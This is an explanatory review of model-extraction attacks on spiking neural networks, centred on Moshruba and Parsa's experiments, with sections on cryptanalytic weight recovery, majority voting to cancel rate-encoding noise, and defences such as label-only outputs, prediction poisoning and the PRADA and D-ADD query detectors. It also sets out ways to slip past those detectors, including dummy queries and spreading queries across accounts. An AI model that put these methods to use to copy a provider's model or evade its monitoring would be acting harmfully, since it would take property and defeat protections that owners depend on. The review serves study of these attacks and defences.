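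In a larger network, the change of slope at each bend gives one neuron's weights up to scale. The attacker must also work out on which side of the bend the neuron is active before calculating the layer's output and moving on to the next layer. Carlini and colleagues' method for finding the active side took exponential time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reports that a 2024 attack reduced this to polynomial time and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters.

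No method can copy every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with a width of 3k need about p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is 256¹⁰, or roughly 10²⁴, queries. The proof uses networks that return zero almost everywhere, so a practical attack has to rely on its target not being built this way.

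### Why threshold neurons need a different method

A threshold neuron outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 above it. Its output is flat on both sides, so it lacks the change in slope that reveals a ReLU neuron's weights. Similarly, a small change in input often leaves a LIF neuron's spike times unchanged. With a leak factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 1, constant inputs of 0.40 and 0.41 both make it spike at steps 3, 6 and 9. At 0.42, the third spike moves to step 8. Between such jumps, the next layer receives identical spikes, so an attacker making tiny changes to the input sees no difference.

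The position of a jump still shows where the neuron's sum crosses the threshold. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first extraction of networks with step functions, both from raw outputs and from labels alone. They had to design separate strategies for different kinds of activation function.

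A spiking network is harder to extract than a network of plain step functions because each neuron's potential carries over from one time step to the next. Memory alone does not rule out exact extraction, since *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends it to recurrent ReLU networks, which also carry information from step to step. But nobody seems to have combined this advance with the one for step functions to recover the parameters of a LIF network from queries. Rate encoding would add another difficulty, because searching for the exact position of a jump requires the same input to give the same answer each time.

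### The strongest attacks on conventional networks

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that could in theory recover a ReLU network exactly from labels alone, but its running time was exponential. Other researchers later announced a polynomial-time version, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questioned whether its running time was in fact polynomial.

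*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports the strongest complete label-only result. The attack uses an existing technique to obtain missing weight information from the points where neurons in the next layer switch on or off. It recovers networks with four and six hidden layers, trained on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, except for neurons that are never or almost never active. The copies agree with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Each layer in these networks has only 16 neurons, whereas Moshruba and Parsa's targets have a layer of 1,000.

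Other attacks extend exact recovery to more types of network. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, recover weights and biases from networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no bends to search for. Shi and Fu attack the gated feed-forward block, a component of modern language models. They reproduce the behaviour of blocks from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with a median error below 1% when the arithmetic is precise enough. However, they query each block directly, which no public service allows, and they estimate that the 9.9 to 28.5 million queries would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

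Combining calculation with training has not yet produced close copies on harder tasks. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) recovers the directions of the weights and then trains on the target's labels, reaching 56.4% and 58.3% agreement with two CIFAR-10 networks. Even this result required access to the targets' gradients, internal activations and parameters, which an ordinary thief would not have.

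For large models, training on answers remains the practical method, and Anthropic has accused its competitors of using it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that this method still recovers useful behaviour when the attacker's data differs from the target's and queries are limited, whether the target returns labels or probabilities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, does not rank extraction methods across papers because they differ in the data, the surrogate's design and the precision of the answers all at once. It recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) addresses the difficulty of comparison for language models by testing attacks under matched conditions and scoring each copy for both capability and agreement.

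The four attacks that Moshruba and Parsa use on spiking networks all date from 2018 or earlier.

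## What changes when the queried model is a spiking network

A spiking network could be harder to copy than a conventional one for two unrelated reasons. Its neurons accumulate input over time, so it might separate the classes along boundaries that an ordinary surrogate model imitates badly. Or its answers might be noisy, because rate encoding makes new random draws for every query. The difference matters to the model's owner because an attacker can average out noise by repeating each query, but this doesn't make a complicated boundary easier to imitate.

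Earlier studies found that spiking networks reveal less about their training data than conventional ones, which encouraged the idea that they also naturally resist theft. In October 2026, Moshruba and Parsa published what appears to be the first systematic test of that idea. In most of their experiments, copies of spiking networks worked as well on real images as copies of conventional ones. The spiking networks did resist extraction in other ways, but mainly because of noise.

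### The targets and the attacks

Moshruba and Parsa trained a conventional target and a spiking target on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). All six networks have two convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, then a layer of 1,000 neurons and an output layer of ten. In the spiking targets, a rate encoder turns each picture into ten time steps of random spikes, and the last two layers consist of LIF neurons.

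Moshruba and Parsa used all four label-only attacks on each target with a budget of 102,400 queries, and the surrogate was always a conventional network. They ran every combination of attack, data set and target three times. They measured agreement on 10,000 test images and 4,000 random static inputs. To test adversarial transfer, they altered 1,000 test images by up to 0.25 per pixel.

The targets differ in accuracy and in how reliably they repeat themselves:

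| Data set | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, spiking | Output consistency of spiking target, test images | Output consistency of spiking target, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.49% | 99.22% | 0.997 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.51% | 90.25% | 0.959 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.21% | 72.56% | 0.809 | 0.547 |

Output consistency is the average share of repeated queries on which a model returns its most frequent label. A conventional target always gives the same answer to a repeated query, so its consistency is 1.

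The noise in the spiking target's input comes from pixels of intermediate brightness. A black pixel never spikes, a white one spikes at every step, and a pixel of 0.5 has an even chance of spiking at each step. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so the target nearly always returns the same label when the same digit is queried again. Photographs and static contain many intermediate values, so their input is noisier. Whether the noise changes the label also depends on how close the input lies to a boundary between classes.

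### Why noise limits every copy

Suppose that the target returns class c for an input x with probability p_c(x). A conventional surrogate always gives the same label for x, so the best it can do is to give the label that the target returns most often:

probability of agreement on x ≤ the largest p_c(x)

Output consistency is the average of this maximum over all inputs. It is therefore the highest expected agreement any surrogate can reach when the evaluator queries the target once per input.

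If the target labels an image 3 in 63.6% of queries and 8 in the other 36.4%, a surrogate that always outputs 3 agrees with it 63.6% of the time, and no surrogate can do better. An exact duplicate of the target would agree with it only 53.7% of the time, because the duplicate's random draws are independent of the target's. Both would output 3 with probability 0.636² and both would output 8 with probability 0.364², which sum to 0.537.

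Moshruba and Parsa estimate consistency from 25 queries per input. The estimate is slightly too high when two classes are almost equally likely. If a target chooses between two labels by a fair coin toss, the more frequent label makes up 58% of 25 answers on average, although the true ceiling is 50%.

The consistency is the highest agreement a copy can attain, so dividing the measured agreement by it gives the fraction of that maximum the copy reached, called the normalised agreement. A copy that agrees with the MNIST target on 0.378 of random inputs has a normalised agreement of about 0.595.

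This correction is useful but somewhat overstates how well the surrogate matches the target. A surrogate that guesses among ten classes at random agrees with any target 10% of the time. Its score stays at 0.10 against a conventional target, but dividing by 0.636 raises it to 0.157 against the spiking one, although the surrogate has learned nothing in either case.

### Agreement on real images

On test images, the spiking target is not noticeably harder to copy. The table gives agreement as a fraction, with the conventional target first and the spiking target second:

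| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 0.961 / 0.903 | 0.775 / 0.778 | 0.244 / 0.269 |
| N I-FGSM | 0.870 / 0.909 | 0.787 / 0.771 | 0.226 / 0.289 |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 0.984 / 0.913 | 0.807 / 0.792 | 0.249 / 0.382 |
| COLOR | 0.834 / 0.881 | 0.728 / 0.735 | 0.307 / 0.354 |

Agreement with the spiking target is lower by more than 0.02 in only two of the 12 combinations, both on MNIST. It is higher by more than 0.02 in six, four of them on CIFAR-10, where every copy is poor. Without CIFAR-10, the average difference in agreement between the two kinds of target is less than 0.01.

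Someone who wants a working substitute for the product therefore loses little or nothing when the original is a spiking network. The exceptions are the two strongest attacks on MNIST, where the copy of the conventional target improves much faster. In separate runs of the Papernot attack, that copy reached an agreement of 0.898 after 800 queries. The copy of the spiking target peaked at 0.896 after 12,800 queries, and its average then fell to 0.859 because two of the three runs got worse.

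Moshruba and Parsa suspect that noisy labels accumulate as the queries move away from real digits. Rate encoding supports this. A black background pixel produces no noise, but if the attack raises its value to 0.1, the pixel spikes at random in one time step out of ten on average, and further rounds can raise the value again. However, Moshruba and Parsa measured consistency only for real images and static, not for the altered images that the attacker sends.

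### Agreement on random inputs

Resistance is easier to find on random inputs. Each cell in the next table gives the agreement with the conventional target, the agreement with the spiking target, and the spiking figure after normalisation:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 0.600 / 0.378 / 0.595 | 0.663 / 0.586 / 0.698 | 0.654 / 0.180 / 0.328 |
| N I-FGSM | 0.211 / 0.352 / 0.554 | 0.351 / 0.125 / 0.150 | 0.629 / 0.194 / 0.354 |
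| T-RND I-FGSM | 0.621 / 0.383 / 0.603 | 0.666 / 0.677 / 0.807 | 0.603 / 0.225 / 0.412 |
| COLOR | 0.309 / 0.147 / 0.231 | 0.632 / 0.171 / 0.204 | 0.146 / 0.373 / 0.682 |

Before normalisation, the copies agree with the spiking target less often in nine of the 12 combinations, and the average difference is 0.191. Normalisation reduces it to 0.039. Moshruba and Parsa conclude that noise in the target's answers accounts for most of the difference.

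The average difference is small, but individual differences are large in both directions. Under COLOR, the spiking target's normalised score is 0.428 lower than the conventional target's on Fashion-MNIST but 0.536 higher on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs of the same attack also differed by up to 0.18. The evidence that noise explains the gaps is clearest for Papernot and T-RND I-FGSM on MNIST, where gaps of more than 0.2 almost vanish. It is weakest on CIFAR-10, where gaps of 0.19 to 0.33 remain for the three gradient-based attacks.

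### Adversarial examples

A copy of the spiking target is much less useful for preparing another attack. On MNIST, T-RND I-FGSM produces a surrogate whose targeted adversarial examples succeed against the conventional target with a frequency of 0.503. Against the spiking target, the figure is 0.154. These are the results for all combinations, again with the conventional target first:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
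|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 0.114 / 0.019 | 0.279 / 0.057 | 0.023 / 0.042 |
| N I-FGSM | 0.010 / 0.037 | 0.243 / 0.091 | 0.028 / 0.042 |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 0.503 / 0.154 | 0.537 / 0.215 | 0.047 / 0.047 |
| COLOR | 0.066 / 0.049 | 0.121 / 0.105 | 0.064 / 0.070 |

Averaged over the table, targeted transfer is 54% lower for the spiking target. The reduction comes from five combinations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because almost nothing transfers to either target on CIFAR-10.

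Non-targeted transfer is lower for the spiking target in nine combinations and by 0.097 on average. But this measure is unreliable for a noisy target, whose label can change even when the input does not. The target's consistency on CIFAR-10 is 0.809, so two queries of the same unaltered image return different labels at least 19% of the time. The reported transfer rates on that data set, 0.301 to 0.408, therefore include many changes that the adversarial examples did not cause, and protection against non-targeted examples may be greater than these rates indicate.

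### Repeating every query

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each input five times and keeping the most frequent label. For the image that the target labels 3 with probability 0.636 and 8 with probability 0.364, the majority is 3 in these cases:

| Answers of 3 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.636⁵ = 0.104 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 × 0.636⁴ × 0.364 = 0.298 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 × 0.636³ × 0.364² = 0.341 |

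The total is about 0.74, so the attacker now records the less common label for 26% of such images instead of 36%. The benefit depends on how noisy the input is. A consistency of 0.80 rises to 0.94, but one of 0.55 rises only to 0.59. With 25 repetitions, the 0.636 in the example would rise to about 0.92, but the budget would cover only 4,096 different inputs.

Majority voting over repeated queries reduces noise in the surrogate's training labels. It does not raise the maximum agreement between the surrogate and the target, because an evaluator who queries the target once per input still gets a noisy answer.

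Moshruba and Parsa tested voting with the Papernot attack on MNIST. The repeated queries counted towards the same budget of 102,400, so the attacker could label at most 20,480 different inputs:

| Target and attacker | Test agreement | Random agreement, normalised | Non-targeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one query per input | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.114 |
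| Spiking, one query per input | 0.903 | 0.595 | 0.245 | 0.019 |
| Spiking, majority of five | 0.902 | 0.658 | 0.636 | 0.120 |

Targeted transfer rises from 0.019 to 0.120, which is as high as for the conventional target. The attacker uses only a fifth as many different inputs but loses no test agreement. Rate encoding thus works like the random noise that some defences add to a model's outputs, and it has the same weakness to repeated queries. Repeating queries is especially easy for someone who owns the device, because nobody monitors their queries.

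The voting experiment covers only one attack on one data set, and the conventional target was not very vulnerable to that attack. The largest gaps in targeted transfer occur under T-RND I-FGSM, which Moshruba and Parsa did not repeat with voting. Voting would probably narrow those gaps too, by an unknown amount.

Voting does not explain the lower test agreement on MNIST either. Agreement stays at 0.902, compared with 0.961 for the conventional target. Consistency on test images is 0.997, so noise in the evaluation cannot account for the difference. Moshruba and Parsa do not identify the cause, but they do not regard the gap as a general property of spiking networks because it does not appear on Fashion-MNIST.

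### How far the experiment reaches

In the spiking targets, only the two fully connected layers consist of LIF neurons. The convolutional layers receive spikes but output continuous values, as in a conventional network, so a chip that sends only binary spikes between layers could not run these networks unchanged. If the dynamics of spiking neurons do make a network harder to imitate, the effect might be stronger in one that spikes throughout.

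The choice of surrogate could bias the comparison the other way. The surrogate has exactly the same design as the conventional target but differs from the spiking target in both its neurons and its treatment of the input. An attacker who suspected a spiking network could train a spiking surrogate instead, and research on other attacks suggests that this might help. In *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, Guan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to identify training images by comparing a spiking target with reference models they had trained themselves. The attack worked better when the reference models were also spiking networks. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Neural Network for Time Series Data* compares two kinds of conventional surrogate for making adversarial examples. The better one was a long short-term memory network, which processes its input step by step and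 keeps a memory, much as a spiking network does.

The two targets also receive slightly different inputs. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, but the attacks can produce values down to −1. The rate encoder sets negative values to 0, while the conventional target and the surrogate process them unchanged. For example, when COLOR darkens a digit, the black background becomes negative for the surrogate but stays black for the spiking target. The surrogate therefore trains on input differences that the spiking target never received.

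Moshruba and Parsa believe that this mismatch explains at least part of the large COLOR gaps on random inputs. It affects the random-input results for every attack on the two greyscale data sets, because half of the random values are negative. It might also contribute to the unexplained gap in test agreement on MNIST, where most of each image is black and voting would not remove the mismatch. It cannot fully explain that gap, though, because Fashion-MNIST images go through the same encoder.

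Having only one target of each kind per data set is another weakness. The three runs vary the seed images, the surrogate's starting weights and the random spikes, but not the trained network under attack. A peculiarity of the one spiking MNIST target could therefore look like an effect of spiking. Training several targets of each kind would show whether the gap persists.

The results on CIFAR-10, the most realistic of the three data sets, provide little evidence about protection because the attacks fail on both targets. The best copy of the spiking target agrees with it on 38% of test images. Stronger attacks that use more varied images exist, but nobody seems to have tried them on a spiking network.

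### Direct encoding, event data and real chips

The most informative missing experiment is an attack on a network with direct encoding. The network's output consistency would be 1, so the attacker would have no noise to remove. If noise is the main source of resistance, the network should be about as easy to copy as a conventional one. If it were harder to copy, the spiking neurons themselves would have to be responsible. Moshruba and Parsa describe direct encoding but tested only rate encoding.

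If the network takes input from an event camera, an attacker who can feed a recording into the device can replay the same spikes and get the same answer each time. An attacker who has to wave a hand in front of the camera cannot repeat the input exactly. The rules for making new queries would also need to change, because they add small amounts to pixel values, whereas an event is either present or absent.

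*BrainLeaks* (Poursiami, Alouani and Parsa, 2024) solved a similar problem for model inversion, an attack that reconstructs typical training examples. One of its methods converts the gradient for each possible spike into −1, 0 or +1 and uses it to remove, keep or add the spike. Another, which worked better on event recordings, adjusts the probability of each spike and samples new spikes from those probabilities. Both methods need white-box access to the target, but an extraction attacker could apply them to a spiking surrogate instead.

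Two other studies trained copies of spiking models, though neither aimed to measure how hard such models are to steal. Riaño and colleagues trained a student model on a spiking model's ordinary outputs to see whether a watermark would carry over. The student's loss (its error on the task) was 2.447, almost the same as the original's 2.442. This shows that copying through outputs can work well on a spiking model, but the study had no conventional model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether spikes made copying harder.

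*Do Spikes Protect Privacy?* (Poursiami, Moshruba and Parsa, 2025) trains surrogates as part of another inversion attack. The spiking targets use rate encoding and have a hidden layer of 3,000 LIF neurons and no conventional layers. The attack sends up to 1.28 million queries, using random inputs and images made by a generator network. On MNIST, the surrogate of the spiking target classified 19.9% of real digits correctly, compared with 68.1% for the surrogate of a conventional target. On random inputs, however, the surrogate of the spiking target matched its target more closely, with a score of 0.954 compared with 0.893.

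This is the opposite of the pattern in the October 2026 experiment, where copies of the spiking target were good on real digits and worse on static. Poursiami and colleagues suggest that spiking networks have fragmented or irregular decision boundaries. But their scores are hard to compare with label agreement because they average the error over all classes. Against a target certain of its answer, a surrogate that gives all ten classes equal probability would score 0.82. The attack also does not query real digits, and Poursiami and colleagues did not repeat queries to isolate the effect of noise. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the boundaries themselves are hard to copy.

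Research on physical chips has concentrated on other attacks. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites work on extracting models by querying chips built with memristors, components whose resistance stores a value, but that work concerns machine-learning hardware in general. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) examines how to recover training data from spiking networks rather than how to copy the model.

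Real hardware could change the result because it adds its own noise. Sorrentino and colleagues list random switching and gradual conductance drift among the properties of memristors that affect security. Random switching could make even a directly encoded network give different answers to the same query, and an attacker could average this out by voting. Drift is slower, so the answers to five queries in quick succession would all contain the same error. Differences between chips might make a copy trained on one device agree less well with another, though they would not make a single chip's answers noisy.

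### Why low leakage of training data does not settle the question

The belief that spiking networks are naturally secure comes largely from studies of membership inference. In *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the simplest network design, the AUCs for the conventional and spiking networks were 0.82 and 0.59 respectively on CIFAR-10, and 0.88 and 0.58 on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

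Later work found a smaller advantage for spiking networks. In Guan and colleagues' strongest attack on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.728 for a spiking network with two time steps and 0.776 with four, compared with 0.825 for a conventional network. When they also deleted random parts of each input and averaged the answers, the four-step AUC rose to 0.808.

Even a large advantage in resisting membership inference would not show that a model is hard to copy. Membership inference works when a model treats its training records differently from similar records it was not trained on, whereas extraction needs only the general rule that connects inputs to labels. A model that has learned a simple rule and memorised no individual records would reveal little about its training data and still be easy to copy.

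*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conventional networks that leaked most about their training data tended to be the hardest to steal. Across five network designs and four image data sets, the success of membership inference and the success of model stealing had a correlation of −0.821. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, the memorising of training examples, which is more common on complex data. They also found that adding noise during training to protect individual records reduced membership inference but was not effective against stealing.

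Resistance to membership inference and resistance to extraction also seem to have different causes in spiking networks. Guan and colleagues used direct encoding, so random spikes cannot explain the advantage they found. In *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) added noise to the inputs and randomly shifted spike timing. Both changes made the networks less accurate, but neither consistently reduced membership inference. Arranging the input spikes in bursts generally did reduce it. For extraction, the encoder's randomness is the best-supported explanation so far.

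## Limiting what the model returns and who may query it

A company that offers a model as a service can put less information in each answer, falsify some answers, or refuse suspicious or excessive queries. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from conventional networks.

### Returning only the label

If a model returns only its top label, an attacker cannot see the probabilities, which show how close an input lies to a boundary between classes. Honest users cannot see them either, so a clinic with an epilepsy detector, for example, could no longer pick out the uncertain cases for a specialist to check.

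Returning only labels, without probabilities, is most effective for simple models. Tramèr and colleagues copied multi-class regression models from labels alone with over 99.9% agreement, but this took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with probabilities.

For deep networks, the benefit of withholding probabilities depends on the task. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) attacked six image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. Returning only the label reduced the accuracy of the best copy by 0.2% on CIFAR-10, but by 23.4% on photographs of 200 bird species. With so many classes, a single label leaves out a lot about which species look alike.

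Label-only attacks have improved greatly since the four that Moshruba and Parsa used. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 93.6%. Their surrogate model started from a network already trained on public photographs. It reached the following agreement:

| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
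|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 84.2% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| Other photographs of the same kinds of object | 72.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 68.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |

The four older attacks reached at most 31% on a conventional CIFAR-10 target with 102,400 queries.

Returning only the predicted label is the strictest output restriction that leaves a classifier useful, and researchers have already tested attacks on spiking networks under it. With only labels to work from on MNIST, Moshruba and Parsa still obtained copies that agreed with the spiking target on 88% to 91% of test images.

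### Rounding the scores

A provider whose customers need probabilities can round them or return only the highest few. Rounding interferes with attacks that solve equations for the weights. In logistic regression, a weighted sum of 1 gives a probability of 0.731. If the provider rounds this to 0.73, the attacker calculates a sum of 0.995, close to the true value. A sum of 7 gives 0.99909, which rounds to 1.00, a probability that no finite sum produces. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing inputs that give probabilities closer to 0.5.

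In tests on multi-class regression models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the class probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than training on labels alone. Few honest users would miss the third decimal place. But rounding cannot protect a model better than withholding the probabilities altogether, because the attacker can always read the top label from the rounded probabilities.

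### What a spiking output reveals

A spiking classifier can return more than a label. An output with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, which gives these limits for a network with ten classes and ten time steps:

| Output | Possible values | Most information per query |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Spike counts | 11 per class | 3.5 bits per class, 34.6 in all |
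| Times of all spikes | 1,024 per class | 10 bits per class, 100 in all |
| Final membrane potentials, as 32-bit numbers | about 4.3 billion per class | 32 bits per class, 320 in all |

In practice, a label from a ten-class model usually gives an attacker less than the maximum of about 3.3 bits of information. If a surrogate predicts the target's label correctly 90% of the time, and the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong, a new label adds only about 0.8 bits on average. Attackers therefore look for inputs on which the surrogate is uncertain.

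The neuron from the earlier examples shows how the kinds of output differ. With a constant input, it behaves as follows over ten steps:

| Input | Spike count | Spike times | Final potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.618 |
| 0.41 | 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.698 |
| 0.42 | 3 | 3, 6, 8 | 0.828 |

The count is the same for all three inputs and the spike times change only for the last, but the potential is different for each. As long as the spike times stay the same, the potential rises at a constant rate of about 8.03 per unit of input. Exact attacks on ReLU networks rely on such constant slopes, which are not visible in the spikes. In a deeper spiking network, the output neuron receives spikes from the previous layer, so its potential moves in jumps instead. The size of each jump still depends on the connection's weight, so potentials could help someone calculate the last layer's weights.

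Returning only labels protects a model's exact weights better than its behaviour. The 102,400 labels in Moshruba and Parsa's experiments contain at most 340,000 bits, while the spiking MNIST target has about 3.2 million parameters, or 101 million bits at 32-bit precision. The attacker cannot recover all the exact weights from the labels, but does not need them to imitate most of the model's answers.

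Rate encoding partly undoes the protection gained by returning only labels. If an attacker sends the same image 25 times and receives the label 3 in 16 of the answers, they can estimate the target's probability of returning that label as 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.1. A network with direct encoding would return the same label all 25 times, so the repeated queries would reveal nothing more.

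Moshruba and Parsa gave the attacker only labels, so their results do not show how much spike counts or potentials would help. Running the same attack on one spiking model with each kind of output would measure the difference.

### Adding misleading noise

Orekondy and colleagues proposed returning probabilities that mislead an attacker who trains on them. Their defence, prediction poisoning, exploits the fact that the attacker trains the surrogate by following gradients. For each query, it looks for false probabilities that would turn the surrogate's gradient as far as possible from the correct direction:

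maximise the angle between Gᵀy and Gᵀỹ, with Σ|y − ỹ| ≤ ε

Here y stands for the true probabilities, ỹ for the returned ones and ε for the largest total change the provider will accept. For each class, the matrix G contains the change in the surrogate's weights that would make that class more likely. The provider does not have the attacker's surrogate, so it calculates G on a stand-in network with random weights. The program tries each class as the false answer, picks the one that changes the gradient's direction the most, and mixes it into the true probabilities as far as ε allows.

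Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the third class is the most misleading. With an ε of 0.5, the user receives 0.51, 0.14 and 0.35, and the top label is still correct. Raising ε to 0.9 changes these values to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, which makes the top label wrong.

On MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the provider's own accuracy by less than 1%. On the bird photographs, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the provider's fell by 2%. These figures understate the harm to users who rely on the probabilities, because the defence distorts the scores even when the label is right. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) reports that the defence increases computation and delay by several orders of magnitude, which would defeat the purpose of a low-power chip.

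The attacker's best response is to ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels. This restored almost all of the copy's accuracy against a version of the defence that never changes the top label, but still left the copy 9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 against the version that sometimes returns a wrong label.

A service that returns only labels can mislead attackers only by giving wrong answers, some of which will go to honest users. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels. In most cases the performance of the attacker's copy fell by no more than 1%. They conclude that no current defence of this preventive kind protects an image classifier that returns only labels.

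Adaptive misinformation is designed to spare honest users by giving false answers, from a second model, only to inputs that look unlike the training data. This takes less computation, under twice that of an unprotected model, but the filter makes mistakes. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% to 91.2% at a mild setting and to 85.1% at the strictest. *Let Them Steal* (2026) still describes this trade-off as an obstacle to using such defences where answer quality matters. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites theoretical work concluding more generally that a reasonably accurate model always leaks information that could help someone copy it, even if its answers are randomised.

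### Fixing the random spikes

A provider could try to stop attackers from averaging out the noise of rate encoding with repeated queries by deriving the encoder's random numbers from the image and a secret key. The same image would then always produce the same spikes and the same label, so repeating a query would reveal nothing new, and the attacker could not estimate the model's probabilities that way. Without the key, the attacker could not predict how the noise would affect a new image.

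The simplest way around this is to change one pixel by one brightness level. The altered image is almost identical to the original but produces entirely new random numbers. A 28 × 28 image has at least 784 such variants, far more than the five answers needed for a majority vote. The encoder could ignore small differences by sorting the 256 brightness levels into 16 groups before it derives the random numbers. But the attacker then only has to move one pixel into the next group, which takes a change of at most 16 levels.

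A sturdier design would use one secret set of random thresholds for all images, with a threshold for each pixel and time step. A pixel would spike whenever its brightness exceeded the threshold. Changing one pixel by one brightness level would then alter a spike only about 4% of the time, so the noise would stay almost the same. The attacker could instead shift the whole image by one pixel, so that every brightness value met different thresholds. Shifts in eight directions give eight variants, and a good classifier should label most of them alike. The surrogate would also learn the effect of the fixed thresholds, so some of the protection might disappear with enough queries.

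The closest experimental evidence comes from prediction poisoning. Orekondy and colleagues tested this defence by letting the attacker query each image several times, with and without random cropping and flipping, and neither method defeated it. This result probably does not apply to random spikes. Averaging tends to cancel independent random errors, but it need not cancel the errors from prediction poisoning, which pushes the answers for similar images in a deliberately chosen direction.

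Fixed randomness would also harm honest users. A user who receives a wrong label by chance would receive it every time they submitted the same image. This would hardly matter for the spiking MNIST target, but about 19% of the CIFAR-10 target's answers on test images differ from the label it gives most often for the same image, and users could no longer correct these errors by repeating the query. With camera images, sensor noise changes some pixels at every exposure, so a scheme that derives the random numbers from the exact image would still produce new spikes for each new photo of the same scene.

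### Detecting suspicious queries

Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, leaves the answers unchanged until it finds signs of an attack. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client with the same label. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attack that makes new images by fixed steps can instead create a spike in the distribution. For example, changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 puts the new image exactly 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, and an attack may make thousands of such images. After 100 queries, PRADA starts scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the distances fit a bell curve, and it raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

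On MNIST, PRADA detected the Papernot attack after 120 queries and T-RND I-FGSM after 130, with no false alarms. By then, each attack had sent only its 100 seed images and a few altered ones. After a detection, the provider can block the client or start returning the second or third most likely class.

PRADA performed worse on traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed the T-RND I-FGSM attack. With a threshold of 0.94, it detected the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on series of photographs of the same sign taken from decreasing distances, like those from a camera in an approaching car. Neuromorphic chips often process a continuous stream from a sensor, so their normal inputs would probably resemble these series.

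An attacker can evade PRADA by adding dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normally distributed again. Juuti and colleagues estimate that 1,600 Papernot queries on MNIST would need at least 14,274 dummies, and that the overhead for other attacks ranges from 300% to 1,000%. Suitable dummies were hard to make, and several simple methods failed. It is easier to spread the queries over several accounts, as in the campaign that Anthropic reported, because PRADA examines each client separately.

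Attackers can also query with real photographs instead of artificial images. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA on an attacker who queries a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100. PRADA's AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The paper's own detector compares an account's latest 16 queries with the training data, class by class, using the features the network computes internally. It reached an AUC of 0.9999 on the same task and delays each answer by less than 5 milliseconds. If an account looks suspicious, the service returns random labels.

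Mixing in realistic images weakens this detector too. Suppose an account passes as honest if one query in ten is realistic. By Mei and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 500 realistic images could send 5,000 queries undetected. Shortening the window from 16 queries to five would reduce this to 2,500, but would give the detector less data for each decision.

Both detectors fail if the attacker's queries look like a customer's. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor should not flag photographs of the right kind of object, or convincing generated ones, because honest users send the same things. Their copies trained on such photographs reached 86% agreement with the target using 10,000 queries. Mei and colleagues reply that someone with enough realistic data could train a model without stealing one, but this holds only if the data is already labelled. Labelling medical recordings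 requires specialists, whereas an attacker can get the labels by querying the target.

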